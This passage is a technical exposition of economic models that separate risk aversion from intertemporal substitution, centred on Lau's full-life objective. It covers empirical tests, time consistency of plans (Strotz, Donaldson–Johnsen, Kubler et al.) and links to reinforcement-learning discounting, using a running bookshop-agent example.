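In his worked formulas Lau takes U to be a discounted sum of period utilities u(cₜ), and gives u and v a power function each:

u(c) = c^(1−σ) / (1−σ)

v(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ),

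with logarithms when σ or ρ equals 1. Here σ measures the agent's dislike of uneven consumption, and 1/σ is its elasticity of intertemporal substitution when nothing is uncertain. The other number, ρ, is its relative risk aversion for gambles over constant levels of lifelong consumption. They play the parts of 1/ψ and γ in the Epstein–Zin formula.

To find c̄, give the constant life the same score as the actual one. With B for the sum of the discount factors, 1 + β + … + β^T, this means

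B c̄^(1−σ) = Σ βᵗcₜ^(1−σ)

c̄ = [(1/B) Σ βᵗcₜ^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ)),

where Σ adds up all periods from 0 to T. Putting c̄ into v and dropping a positive constant gives the objective

E[ (1/(1−ρ)) (Σ βᵗcₜ^(1−σ))^((1−ρ)/(1−σ)) ].

When σ = ρ, the outer exponent is 1 and the objective becomes E[Σ βᵗcₜ^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ)], which is the discounted sum. For any other pair of values, the amount that consumption in one period adds to the objective depends on consumption in the others. When σ = 0, the agent doesn't mind uneven consumption and applies its risk attitude to the discounted total. The bookshop agent that maximised the expected square root of the year's profit is an example, with ρ = ½ and no discounting.

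The table gives the constant consumption that is exactly as good as the even lottery over (9, 1) and (16, 16), for several values of the two numbers.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = ½ | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| σ = ½ | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| σ = 1 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| σ = 2 | 8.9 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 3.2 |

A designer who uses the discounted sum can choose only from the diagonal that runs from 10.5 to 3.2.

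The designer can also learn the two numbers by asking the owner different questions. *Substitution, Risk Aversion and Asset Prices*, which uses a closely related objective, suggests inferring risk aversion from bets on permanent consumption. The designer could ask what steady profit the owner would accept in place of an even chance of a steady 50 or a steady 100. An answer of about 60.6 would mean that ρ is 4. The designer could then find σ by asking about profits that vary from year to year but are certain.

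### How the past enters

The sum inside the objective starts at period 0, no matter how late in its life the agent is choosing. Lau grants that the objective doesn't meet the usual definition of time consistency, but he disputes that definition.

Suppose the agent with σ = ½ and ρ = 1 is in the second of its two periods and has an even chance of receiving 1 or 16. If it received nothing in the first period, the two possible lives have constancy equivalents of 0.25 and 4, and the gamble is as good as a sure 4 in the second period. If it received 16 in the first period, the constancy equivalents are 6.25 and 16, and the gamble is as good as a sure 5.4. An Epstein–Zin agent with the same attitudes to risk and time would value the gamble at a sure 4 in both cases.

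How much the past affects current choices depends on the problem. In the examples in *Substitution, Risk Aversion and Asset Prices*, it has little effect on investors' current portfolio choices.

### Horizons, periods and several goods

A full-life objective depends on when the life ends. Lau assumes that the agent knows this, concedes that the assumption is unrealistic, and suggests that β could partly represent the probability that life continues. This is exact for a discounted sum if that probability is the same in every period, because multiplying a period's utility by the probability of reaching it gives its expected contribution. It is only approximate when σ and ρ differ, because an uncertain ending is a gamble between whole lives of different lengths, and the agent ought to apply its attitude to risk to that gamble too.

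The length of a period also matters, because the objective ignores ups and downs within a period. A shop whose profit alternates between high and low every month looks perfectly steady if the designer uses two-month periods.

If the agent receives several goods at once, Lau first replaces each period's bundle with a single number, x, chosen so that having x units of every good would be as good as having the bundle. He then proceeds as before, with a third number setting how readily the agent trades one good for another within a period. The choice of units matters. In Lau's example, a worker earns $40,000 a year and has 6,760 hours of leisure. Counting income in units of six dollars makes the two quantities about equal, so "the same amount of both" describes a life the worker might actually lead.

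### When good periods come together

The two functions have opposing effects when an agent chooses between lotteries that differ only in how good and bad periods combine. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of (9, 9) and (1, 1), and the other gives an even chance of (9, 1) and (1, 9). With σ = ½, both lives in the second lottery are equivalent to a constant 4, so the lottery is worth 4. The first lottery gives a constant 9 or a constant 1, so its value depends on ρ. It is worth 5 if ρ is 0, 4 if ρ is ½, and 3 if ρ is 1.

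So the agent prefers the mixed lottery when ρ is greater than σ, and the lottery of extremes when ρ is smaller. Economists call the preference for the mixed lottery correlation aversion, meaning a dislike of good periods coming with other good periods and bad with bad. The example also explains why the formula does not turn into a discounted sum when the agent is neutral to risk (ρ = 0). The agent still dislikes unevenness, and the mixed lottery guarantees an uneven life.

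These results depend on removing unevenness first and risk second. Lau also considers the reverse order, which Selden and Stux's agent follows. In both lotteries, each period taken alone offers an even chance of 9 or 1, which is worth 3 to an agent with a logarithmic attitude to risk. Removing risk first therefore reduces both lotteries to a constant 3, so the agent values them equally.

The reverse order, which Selden's 1978 theory uses, suits somebody who doesn't care whether the bad periods come together. Lau therefore goes too far in calling it "wrong" for treating the periods as isolated objects.

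### The resemblance to Kihlstrom and Mirman

Lau's objective has a precedent in papers from 1974 and 1981, in which Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman studied risk aversion for people who consume several goods. They applied an increasing function h to a utility function U over bundles and took the expectation, which gives E[h(U(c))]. If the goods are consumption in different periods, this has the same form as Lau's objective, as he acknowledges. The full-life objective that Epstein discussed and rejected belongs to the same family.

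Lau defines risk aversion on an amount of consumption, whereas Kihlstrom and Mirman define it on utility. Suppose an agent has σ = ρ = ½ and no discounting, and U is the sum of the square roots of its consumption in each period. Its h is then a straight line, so the agent looks indifferent to risk. If we start instead from the square of U, which ranks sure lives in the same way, h becomes a square-root curve and the agent looks risk-averse, although its choices are the same. On Lau's scale its risk aversion is ½ in both cases, because the constant level of consumption that is as good as a given life doesn't depend on which of these functions we use to find it.

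This makes agents easier to compare. Kihlstrom and Mirman compare two agents' risk aversion only if both rank sure bundles identically. Lau's doctoral dissertation, *Three Essays in Applied Economic Theory* (2012), compares agents whose rankings of sure lives differ. A designer could therefore say that one bookshop agent is more cautious than another about the level of lifelong profit, even if only one dislikes profit that varies from quarter to quarter.

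On either scale, the agent responds to risk in the life as a whole. *On Risk Aversion, Classical Demand Theory, and KM Preferences* makes the corresponding point about goods, that the effect of risk aversion depends on how risky the resulting utility is. A risky good need not make utility equally risky. For the bookshop, a large swing in one quarter's profit matters less if another quarter tends to offset it.

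Other economists applied non-additive expected utility to share prices at about the same time. Van den Heuvel (2008), in *Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices*, used it to describe consumers who mind persistent shocks more than temporary ones.

### What the 2019 article keeps

The journal article keeps the separation of the two attitudes and the result that the model reduces to the discounted sum when the functions are equal. Lau also lets the agent trade what it wins to improve its consumption, which the working paper did not include.

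Trading changes what a lottery is worth. If the agent with σ = ½ can borrow and save without interest, it can turn (9, 1) into (5, 5), which raises the constancy equivalent from 4 to 5. News also becomes useful. Suppose the agent receives 4 now and 1 or 9 later, and its attitude to risk is logarithmic. If it hears the outcome at once, it can spread a total of 5 or 13 evenly, and its prospects are worth a constant 4.03. If it has to decide before it hears, it does best by saving about 0.9, and its prospects are worth a constant 3.85. This is why Lau says in his dissertation that an agent that can trade is not indifferent to when lotteries resolve. The agent still attaches no value to news it cannot use.

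The argument that an agent should keep its past in its objective has a less certain place in the published work. It takes up about a quarter of the 2008 working paper, and the dissertation has a section of about three pages on time consistency. The 2019 article's abstract presents the two-step method and its results on risk aversion but does not mention past consumption or time consistency. "Time consistency" was a keyword in 2008 but not in 2019. The full argument is still found in the working paper, which has not been through a journal's peer review.

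### A test on Danish adults

The experiment Andersen and colleagues published in 2018 is the closest thing to an empirical test of the power-function form. Coauthor Morten Lau is a different economist from Chi-Lei Oscar Lau. Their model applies a power function with parameter η to a discounted sum of power utilities with parameter r. This is the same formula, with r in place of σ and r + η(1 − r) in place of ρ. When η is zero, the model is a plain discounted sum.

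In the autumn of 2009, 413 people chose between lotteries that paid immediately, and between smaller amounts sooner and larger amounts later. They also made 40 choices between mixed lotteries and lotteries of extremes. In one version, the mixed lottery gave a 10% chance of 3,850 kroner on the first date and 100 on the second, and otherwise paid 100 on the first and 3,850 on the second. The alternative gave a 10% chance of 3,850 on both dates and otherwise paid 100 on both. The 10% chance then rose in steps to 100%. At 100%, the alternative was certain to pay more, so the choice tested whether subjects preferred more money to less.

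The researchers needed all three kinds of choice because no two of the tasks could separate η, r and the discount rate. A subject might prefer the mixed lottery because of η, but the strength of that preference also depends on r and the discount rate.

They estimated r at 0.35, the discount rate at 11.4% a year and η at 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval for η of 0.23 to 0.40. In the notation used above, σ is 0.35 and ρ is about 0.56. When they set η to zero, the model fitted significantly worse and the estimate of r rose to 0.55. With η at zero, the model is a discounted sum with only one curve, so it can only represent people's caution about whole streams as a dislike of unevenness.

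The effect was large in money terms. A lottery with equal chances of paying 3,850 kroner on both dates or 100 on both pays an average total of 3,950. According to the estimates, a typical subject would give up 1,522 kroner of that for certainty, and correlation aversion accounts for 612 of the 1,522. The finding also held when the model was changed. Allowing for subjects misweighing probabilities raised η to 0.47, and using other ways of discounting the future hardly changed η.

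Individuals vary a good deal around the average. Andersen and colleagues estimated η to be 0.25 higher for women than for men, and 0.25 higher for the young than for people over 40. Their model classed only about 5% of their Danish sample as neutral towards correlation or in favour of it, while Rohde and Yu found far more such people. The 5% figure is a prediction from the fitted model, so it probably understates how much individuals differ.

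A more serious worry is that the subjects were paid in money, which they did not have to spend on the day it arrived. Andersen and colleagues assume that their subjects could not freely borrow and save around the payments. If they could, the mixed lottery offered a sure total of 3,950 kroner, and the alternative offered a total of either 7,700 or 200. Choosing the mixed lottery would then be ordinary caution about the total, and even someone whose utility is a discounted sum over consumption could make that choice. The rejection of the additive form therefore depends on the assumption that people spent each payment at about the time they received it.

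Even on that assumption, the experiment gives no reason to prefer Lau's objective to Epstein–Zin utility. Stanca shows that a Kreps–Porteus agent also prefers the mixed lottery if news arrives at the same time in both lotteries and φ, which sets the agent's attitude to risk, is concave. The two objectives can even give identical values. For example, an Epstein–Zin agent with ψ = 2, γ = 1 and equal weight on two periods, which learns before the first payment which life it will have, values (9, 1) at 4, (16, 16) at 16 and an even chance of the two at 8, as Lau's method does. When all uncertainty ends before consumption begins, both objectives reduce each life to its constancy equivalent and then allow for risk.

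To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to vary when subjects learn the outcome or what they have already received. For example, one group could get 16 and another nothing, and subjects in both could then state the sure amount they value as much as an even chance of 1 or 16. With σ = ½ and ρ = 1, Lau's objective predicts 5.4 from the first group and 4 from the second, while the recursive one predicts 4 from both. The first group would need to have consumed its 16 by then, because unspent money could also make a recursive agent more willing to take risks.

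## Whether the agent keeps to its plan

Economists have long worried that an agent with an objective like Lau's will make a plan and then abandon it. The worry is justified only for an agent that drops past periods from its objective as they go by.

### Strotz's definition

The usual definition of inconsistency goes back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). In it, a person chooses the best plan for using up a stock of goods and is free to reconsider it later. He is inconsistent if he departs from the plan even though his wants and means have turned out as he expected. By this definition, a bookshop agent is inconsistent if it cancels an order after a week in which nothing unexpected happened, but not if it cancels because a flood has closed the street.

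Strotz left risk out of his model, and the inconsistency he found comes from discounting. Suppose an agent gives profit a weight of 1 in the current quarter, 0.5 one quarter away and 0.45 two quarters away. In quarter 0, it prefers 120 in quarter 2, which scores 54, to 100 in quarter 1, which scores 50. In quarter 1, the 120 scores 60 and the 100 scores 100, so the agent takes the 100. Strotz showed that such an agent is sure to keep to its plans only if the weights fall at a constant rate, because the relative weight of any two dates then stays the same as they approach.

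His objective, written for separate periods instead of continuous time, is

Φ_τ = λ(0 − τ)u(c₀) + λ(1 − τ)u(c₁) + … + λ(T − τ)u(c_T)

where τ is the present period and λ is the weight that a period gets for its distance from the present. The sum starts at period 0 even when τ is much later. Strotz remarks that history has already settled the past terms, and that keeping them allows for a person who enjoys his memories. In a footnote he mentions that the weight of a date could drop to zero once the date has passed, and says that his formula excludes this.

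Strotz's formula does not assume that the agent forgets its history, though Lau objects to the definition on that ground. Strotz tests whether the plan that was best at one date is still best at a later one, given what the agent has consumed in between. An agent that ranks whole lives in the same way at every date passes that test, so Lau did not need to concede that his objective fails it.

### Starting afresh each period

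The forgetting comes in with an objection that Epstein and Zin raised in 1989, in the article that extended recursive utility. Their target was Kihlstrom and Mirman's utility, and Lau restates the objection for his own power-function form. Suppose the agent has reached period R. Let A stand for what past consumption contributes to the sum inside the objective, and X for what present and future consumption contribute:

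A = Σ βᵗcₜ^(1−σ), added up over periods 0 to R − 1

X = Σ β^(t−R)cₜ^(1−σ), added up over periods R to T.

If the agent could have foreseen its present situation from period 0, it would have ranked its options by

E[ (1/(1−ρ)) (A + β^R X)^((1−ρ)/(1−σ)) ].

If it starts afresh in period R, as though its life were just beginning, it ranks them by

E[ (1/(1−ρ)) X^((1−ρ)/(1−σ)) ].

When ρ equals σ, the objective is a discounted sum, so A drops out and the two rankings agree. Otherwise, they can disagree about lotteries over the rest of the agent's life, unless the curve has one of a few special shapes, such as the exponential. When they disagree, the agent may choose an option that it would have rejected in advance, even if it had known exactly what circumstances it would face.

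Starting afresh means setting A to zero, which is unlikely to reflect the agent's actual past. If σ is below 1, the restarted agent behaves as if it had consumed nothing so far. If σ is above 1, it behaves as if its past consumption had been unlimited, because c^(1−σ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows.

Lau replies that only the first of the two formulas is the agent's objective. The agent has one objective from the start of its life to the end,

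E[v(c̄) | I],

where I is the information it has in the current period, including what it has consumed so far. Time changes I and nothing else. In Lau's view, the second formula describes an agent that economists have invented by making it forget. He asks why an agent that cared in period 0 about the balance between c₀ and later consumption should ignore c₀ in period 1. And if it knew in period 0 that it was going to ignore c₀, why did it care about that balance in the first place?

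This is a good reply to the objection. Lau also brings the same charge of amnesia against every recursive objective, but there it is much weaker. In period 0, an Epstein–Zin agent cares how c₀ compares with later consumption, but it ranks what might follow c₀ the same way whether c₀ is large or small. So it can ignore c₀ in period 1 without losing anything it needs to carry out its earlier plan. The restarted agent, however, ignores something that its earlier ranking of the future depended on.

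### Three agents and one choice

A small example shows the difference. In quarter 0 the bookshop will earn a profit of 10. In quarter 1, its last, the agent can either sell a school a fixed order of books for a sure profit of 4 or take a stall at an outdoor fair, which will bring 9 in good weather and 1 in bad, with equal probability. The agent adds up profits without discounting, and its attitude to risk is logarithmic, so it values an even chance of two amounts at the square root of their product.

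A full-life agent compares totals. With 10 already earned, the school order gives it 14 and the stall gives it 11 or 19. Since 11 × 19 is 209 and 14 × 14 is only 196, it takes the stall. If it had earned nothing in quarter 0, it would have compared 4 × 4 = 16 with 1 × 9 = 9 and taken the order. For a past profit of S, it takes the order when

(S + 4)² > (S + 1)(S + 9),

which simplifies to S < 3.5. On average the stall pays 1 more than the order, and the risk matters less to the agent when it is a smaller part of the total.

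A recursive agent values the stall at √(1 × 9) = 3 and the order at 4, so it takes the order whatever it earned in quarter 0. It also plans in quarter 0 to take the order, because the whole plan is worth 10 + 4 = 14 with the order and 10 + 3 = 13 with the stall.

In each quarter, the third agent counts only the profit from that quarter onward. In quarter 0 that means the total over both quarters, as it does for the full-life agent, so it values the stall at √209, or about 14.46, and the order at 14. It therefore plans to take the stall. In quarter 1 it counts only that quarter's profit, values the stall at 3, and takes the order instead.

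| Agent | Choice after earning 0 | Plan when it expects to earn 10 | Choice after earning 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-life | order | stall | stall |
| Recursive | order | order | order |
| Restarting | order | stall | order |

Only the restarting agent breaks its plan. The full-life agent chooses differently after different histories, but it planned to do so. Suppose the profit in quarter 0 is equally likely to be 0 or 10. At the start, the full-life agent values the rule "take the order after 0 and the stall after 10" at 7.60, compared with 7.48 for always taking the order and 6.59 for always taking the stall, so planning to do the same thing after both histories would be worse by its own standard.

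The recursive agent cares when news arrives, so it would prefer the stall if it could learn the stall's takings in quarter 0, before it received the first 10. But with either timing, it ranks the stall and the order the same way in advance as it does at the time, so it has not changed its mind when it takes the order in quarter 1.

The restarting agent can lose money because it doesn't keep to its plan. Suppose it has the school order and a rival has the stall. In quarter 0, the rival offers the stall in return for the order and 0.4. Accepting would give the agent 9.6 and an even chance of 1 or 9, which it values at 14.04. Keeping the order would give it 14, so it accepts. In quarter 1, the rival offers the order back in return for the stall and another 0.9. The order would now bring the agent 3.1 after the payment, and it values the stall at 3, so it accepts again. It ends up with the order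 it started with and a total of 12.7, instead of the 14 it would have had by refusing both offers. The recursive agent would refuse the first exchange, while the full-life agent would accept the first and refuse the second.

### Which kinds of dependence on the past are compatible with keeping a plan

Donaldson and Johnsen (1985) dealt with the general case in *The Structure of Intertemporal Preferences under Uncertainty and Time Consistent Plans*. Kubler and colleagues use a version of Donaldson and Johnsen's definition of consistency. It concerns two plans that differ only in what follows one particular situation. If the agent prefers the first plan now, it must also prefer the first plan's continuation if that situation arises.

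Donaldson and Johnsen allow the later ranking to depend on what the agent has consumed along the way. As Kubler and colleagues summarise the result, plans are consistent if and only if the agent's later utility function in each situation can be embedded in its earlier one. With two periods and n possible situations in the second, the earlier objective must have the form

V₀ = F(c₀, V₁(c₀, p₁), …, Vₙ(c₀, pₙ)),

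where pᵢ is what the agent will receive if situation i arises, Vᵢ is the function by which it will then rank its options, and F rises with every Vᵢ. Past consumption c₀ may appear inside each Vᵢ. What the agent would have received in the situations that did not arise may not.

The full-life agent fits this form. Its value in each situation is the expected logarithm of c₀ plus the new profit, and F averages those values, weighted by their probabilities. The recursive agent also fits, with c₀ missing from every Vᵢ. The restarting agent doesn't fit, because after a profit of 10 its later function ranks the order above the stall, while its earlier objective ranks the stall above the order. No F that rises with the later values can reverse their ranking.

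So the agent can take the past into account, provided it does so in its later choices exactly as it did when planning. An agent with habits can meet this requirement. For example, an agent whose standards rise after a good quarter keeps to its plans if they allowed for the rise, but breaks them if it expected its standards to stay the same.

Partial forgetting is more of a problem, because it can make the agent abandon its plan. Suppose the bookshop earns 10 in quarter 0 and nothing in quarter 1, and then faces the choice between the order and the stall in quarter 2. An agent that counts only profit from the previous quarter onwards will plan in quarter 1 to take the stall, because it still counts the 10. In quarter 2, the 10 is too old to count, so the agent takes the order. Gradually giving past profit less weight has the same effect. If profit loses half its weight with each quarter that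 passes, the 10 counts as 5 when the agent plans in quarter 1, which is above the switching point of 3.5, but as only 2.5 when it chooses in quarter 2, which is below it.

Lau's discounting also weights periods differently, but it does not cause this problem. Its weights depend on how far a period is from the start of the agent's life, which never changes, whereas the fading weights depend on how far the period is from the present.

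Consistency does not require expected utility either. Chew and Epstein (1989) cite Donaldson and Johnsen for this point, and Epstein–Zin utility is an example. Requiring an agent to keep to its plans therefore rules out neither Lau's objective nor the recursive one, so whether the past should count has to be decided on other grounds.

### Binding the later agent

Some economists want Kihlstrom and Mirman's separation of the two attitudes but do not want past consumption in the objective. They therefore have to use the restarting agent, and they need to explain how it behaves.

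Strotz described three possibilities. In the first, the agent doesn't notice the problem and follows whichever plan looks best at each date. Strotz called such an agent a spendthrift, and economists now call it naive. This is the agent that the rival shop exploited. In the second, the agent binds itself to its first plan, which Strotz called precommitment. His example was choosing to have his own academic salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest.

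In quarter 0 of the bookshop example, the restarting agent would pay up to about 0.44 (the x that solves (11 − x)(19 − x) = 196) for a contract that forced it to take the stall. Under the contract, it does what the full-life agent does without one. The same holds more generally for Lau's power functions. At the start of life there is no past, so the full-life and restarting objectives are the same and both agents prefer the same plan. Later, the restarting agent has to be forced to carry out that plan, whereas the full-life agent does so because it still thinks the plan is best.

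In *Equilibrium control theory for Kihlstrom–Mirman preferences in continuous time*, De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues (2024) leave to future work the objective that includes past consumption, but they suspect it is related to precommitment. The argument just given confirms this for power functions.

Precommitment requires a binding device, and the agent loses the freedom to respond to events the plan did not cover. Strotz thought people do not bind themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open.

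### Planning around the later agent

Strotz's third possibility is consistent planning, in which the agent considers only plans that it will carry out. It works out what it will do in the last period, takes that as given when it chooses in the period before, and so on back to the present. Strotz compared this to a family estate run by the eldest of several brothers, each with his own favourites. Each year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over. The brother in charge has to allow for what his successors will do.

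In *Risk aversion and the elasticity of substitution in general dynamic portfolio theory*, Kihlstrom (2009) applied this approach to investors who maximise the expected value of a curved function of present and future consumption. He also interpreted the approach as a game in which the investor at each date is a separate player.

In the bookshop example, an agent that plans in this way knows in quarter 0 that it will take the school order, so its prospects are worth 14. It also has a motive to influence its later choice. Suppose it can spend 1 in quarter 0 to advertise the stall, which would raise the stall's takings by 0.8 whatever the weather. The advertisement loses money, but the stall would then bring 1.8 or 9.8. The agent will value this at 4.2 in quarter 1, enough to make it choose the stall. Seen from quarter 0, the resulting totals of 10.8 and 18.8 are worth 14.25, which is better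 than 14, so the agent buys the advertisement.

The agent that plans consistently keeps to its plan, but the plan includes the advertisement, a losing investment whose only purpose is to change the agent's later behaviour. The full-life agent takes the stall without the advertisement and gets 14.46. Consistent planning therefore requires the agent to give up the plan it thinks best at the start for one it can rely on itself to follow.

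The method still yields definite predictions about markets, and De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues summarise two of Kihlstrom's results. If consumption growth in one period is independent of growth in the next, his investors can demand a higher premium on shares than investors who maximise a discounted sum of utilities if and only if their elasticity of intertemporal substitution is lower than the discounted sum implies. The premium therefore depends on attitudes to both risk and substitution over time. When there is no safe asset, more risk-averse investors save less if the elasticity is above 1 and more if it is below 1.

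### The same approach in continuous time

De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues extended consistent planning to an agent that acts continuously. They started from a method that Tomas Björk and two coauthors developed for an agent that acts in separate periods. The method uses a function f(x, z), the expected value of the objective if the agent is in state x, adds an amount z to the utility still to come, and follows the equilibrium plan from now on. When the agent chooses an action, it sets z to the utility of that action, because the present and the future cannot be valued separately when the objective is curved.

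In the bookshop example, the equilibrium plan takes the order in quarter 1, so f(z) = log(z + 4). In quarter 0, the agent sets z to its profit of 10 and gets log 14. In quarter 1, it carries nothing over and decides as if z were zero. The method keeps a running total to evaluate earlier decisions but discards it at each new decision. A full-life agent would keep the total and could treat it as part of the state.

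In continuous time, departing from the plan at a single moment has no effect, so equilibrium is defined using departures over short intervals. De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues consider an agent that departs from the plan for an interval of length h and then returns to it. They call the plan an equilibrium if the gain per unit of time from departing does not tend to a positive value as h shrinks to zero. This condition is fairly weak, because the agent could still gain from a departure if the gain shrinks faster than h. They leave open whether equilibria in two stricter senses exist for these preferences.

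Their main theorem is that a pair of functions describes an equilibrium plan and its value if it solves a certain system of differential equations and meets some smoothness conditions. The theorem assumes that an equilibrium plan exists. A modeller can use it to check a candidate, but not to prove that an equilibrium exists or that it is the only one.

De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues then apply the theorem to an investor who divides wealth between a safe account paying 2% a year and shares with an expected return of 9% and a volatility of 20%. The investor always keeps the same fraction of wealth in shares. With relative risk aversion of 3, that fraction is 0.07/(3 × 0.2²), or about 58%. A recursive investor with the same risk aversion would choose the same fraction, and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution does not affect it. Kihlstrom seems to have concluded from a two-period version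 that it would, but De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues point out that he had no explicit solution to show how.

Consumption is nearly the same as well. In simulations over 40 years, with initial wealth of $1,000, an elasticity of ½ and risk aversion of 3, the investor consumed at an average rate of $46.34 a year in year 5 and $139.76 in year 35, compared with $46.71 and $137.43 for the recursive investor. With risk aversion of 10, the gap was also below 2% in both years.

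Some of the remaining difference is numerical error. At a risk aversion of 2, both objectives reduce to the same discounted sum, so their results should be identical, but average wealth in year 35 still differs by 1.4%. Consumption differs by less than 0.2%, so the small consumption gaps at higher risk aversion are probably real.

It makes sense that the two investors choose similarly. In the last period of any problem, a restarting agent and a recursive agent with the same attitudes make identical choices, because both count only that period. They can differ only in how their earlier decisions account for later periods. The distribution of returns in the simulated market also stays the same throughout, so the investor learns nothing along the way about how good future returns will be. The two investors' choices might differ more in a market where good or bad times persist.

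This makes it unclear what the extra work achieves. The solution generally requires infinitely many linked equations, although two to ten are enough for the values in the simulations. A modeller willing to leave out the past could use Epstein–Zin utility, get almost the same behaviour in this market, and have an agent whose earlier and later preferences agree. The main reason to prefer the equilibrium approach is that its agent does not pay for news it cannot use.

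### Restricting the environment

Kubler and colleagues take another approach for Selden and Stux's agent, which adds up each period's certainty equivalent. This agent ignores the past, as the restarting agent does, but breaks its plans for a different reason.

Suppose profits add up over time, the attitude to risk is logarithmic, and the bookshop will earn 4 in quarter 1 for certain. At the start of quarter 1, the agent will hear whether quarter 2 will bring 16 or 1, which are equally likely. After bad news, it could spend 1.5 on repairs to raise quarter 2's profit from 1 to 2. Before the news, the agent values its prospects without repairs at 4 + √(16 × 1) = 8. With repairs after bad news, it values them at √(4 × 2.5) + √(16 × 2), or about 8.82, so it plans to make the repairs. If the news is bad, the good outcome is no longer possible, and the agent compares 4 + 1 = 5 without repairs to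 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 with them, so it leaves the shop unrepaired.

The agent had valued the repairs as insurance against a bad outcome, and they lose that value once the outcome is known. Recording past consumption would not help the agent keep to its plan. Its later ranking cannot be embedded in its earlier one, because the value of a profit after bad news in the earlier ranking depends on what the profit would have been after good news.

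Kubler and colleagues leave the objective unchanged and ask when the agent never meets a conflict of this kind. They consider a consumer who decides each period how much to consume and how to invest the rest, with one power function for time and another for risk. The certainty-equivalent return is the sure return that the consumer finds as good as the best available portfolio. In this setting, the consumer keeps to its plan if and only if, at any given date, this return is the same in every situation that could have arisen. The return may still change from one date to the next.

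For example, suppose that after good news the only available asset will multiply savings by 1 or 1.5 with equal chance, and after bad news by 0.75 or 3 with equal chance. A consumer with relative risk aversion of 2 finds both prospects as good as a sure return of 1.2. It will want to save the same share of its wealth after either piece of news, so it has no reason to revise its plan. A consumer with relative risk aversion of 1 finds the first prospect as good as a sure return of 1.22 and the second as good as a sure return of 1.5, and in general it will want to save a different share after each. The condition therefore depends on the agent as well as on the market. A simple way to guarantee it for every such agent is to assume that, at any given date, the odds of each return are the same in all situations.

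The drawback of this approach is that the agent's consistency depends on its environment. Economists often assume that returns in one period are independent of earlier ones, a convenient condition for their models. But a designer who cannot choose the market in which an agent will operate cannot be sure that this condition holds.

Kubler and colleagues also estimated how much is lost when the condition fails. They compared a consumer bound to its original plan with one that plans around its later choices, using a calibrated model of share prices in which the economy is in one of two states. With relative risk aversion of 10, the loss was very small for elasticities of intertemporal substitution up to 0.5, about 1% for elasticities between 0.5 and 0.75, and about 4% at 1.5. They could construct examples with much larger losses but doubt that these arise in practice. Their estimates are for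 a consumer in a simple market, and an agent with more varied decisions, such as whether to repair a shop, may depart from its plan more often.

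## When an expected-utility agent can ignore its past

An agent that maximises expected utility over its whole life generally has to remember its past payoffs to keep to its plans. The discounted sum is one exception, and some of the others let a designer make the agent more cautious without making its choices depend on its past.

### The form the objective must take

Let w(c₀, x) be the utility of a life with c₀ in period 0 and the stream x afterwards. Once the agent has received c₀, it ranks lotteries over x by E[w(c₀, x)]. It can ignore the past if this ranking is the same for every c₀.

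Suppose there is a best and a worst possible future, and the agent is not indifferent between them. For any other future x there is a break-even probability p(x), at which the agent finds x exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best future with probability p(x) and the worst otherwise. If the agent ranks lotteries the same way after every c₀, then p(x) cannot depend on c₀. Expected utility therefore gives

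w(c₀, x) = w(c₀, worst) + p(x)[w(c₀, best) − w(c₀, worst)].

The first term and the bracket depend only on c₀. Calling them a(c₀) and b(c₀), and writing w₁ for p, we get

w(c₀, x) = a(c₀) + b(c₀)w₁(x), with b(c₀) > 0.

The expected utility theorem gives the same result even without a best and a worst future, because two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their origin and scale. Conversely, multiplying every option's utility by the same positive b(c₀) and adding the same a(c₀) leaves the order of the options unchanged.

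The bookshop agent that maximises the expected square root of the year's profit does not fit this form. With one quarter left and nothing earned so far, it is indifferent between a sure 40 and a 63% chance of 100 with nothing otherwise. With 100 already earned, the break-even probability falls to 44%, so the agent refused an even chance of 100 in the first case and accepted it in the second.

If the agent can ignore its past at every date, the formula applies again to w₁ and so on through its life:

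w = a₀(c₀) + b₀(c₀)a₁(c₁) + b₀(c₀)b₁(c₁)a₂(c₂) + …

In the discounted sum, every b is the constant β. In general, b can vary, so a good quarter can make the agent care less about everything that follows, as long as its concern for all of it falls by the same proportion.

Such an agent can still care about how good and bad quarters combine. Recall the choice between a lottery that guarantees one high and one low quarter, in either order, and a lottery that gives two high quarters or two low ones. Under the formula, the value of the mixed lottery exceeds the value of the other by

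½[b(L) − b(H)][w₁(H) − w₁(L)].

The agent prefers the mixed lottery if b falls as profit rises. Therefore, if a shop could survive one bad quarter but not two, its owner can have an agent that avoids two bad quarters when it plans ahead but whose later choices do not depend on what it has earned.

### The same form in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, a policy's score is the expected sum of its rewards, usually discounted at a constant rate. The rewards are Markov, meaning each depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Reinforcement learning researchers have asked which preferences such a score can represent, and arrived at the formula above.

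Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy. He used seven axioms. Four are versions of the standard axioms of expected utility: asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity. The other three concern time:

- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies are equally good if they lead to exactly the same process from the starting state.
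- Dynamic consistency: the agent prefers an action followed by policy π to the same action followed by policy π′ if and only if it prefers π to π′ from the distribution of states that the action leads to.
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows a policy for n steps and then switches to another, the value approaches that of never switching as n grows.

The theorem is that the utility of taking action d in state s and then following π has the form

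U(s, d, π) = r(s, d) + m(s, d)E[U(s′, π)],

where s′ is the next state, r is a reward and m is a positive multiplier on the value of what follows. The multiplier plays the part of b, and the proof uses the same uniqueness argument.

Pitis assumes history independence separately, before introducing the seven axioms. He calls it "Markov preference" and assumes it because otherwise the ranking of policies from a given state could reverse depending on how the agent got there. He defends the assumption on practical grounds, for example that many reinforcement-learning agents see only the current state, but these grounds don't make it a requirement of rationality.

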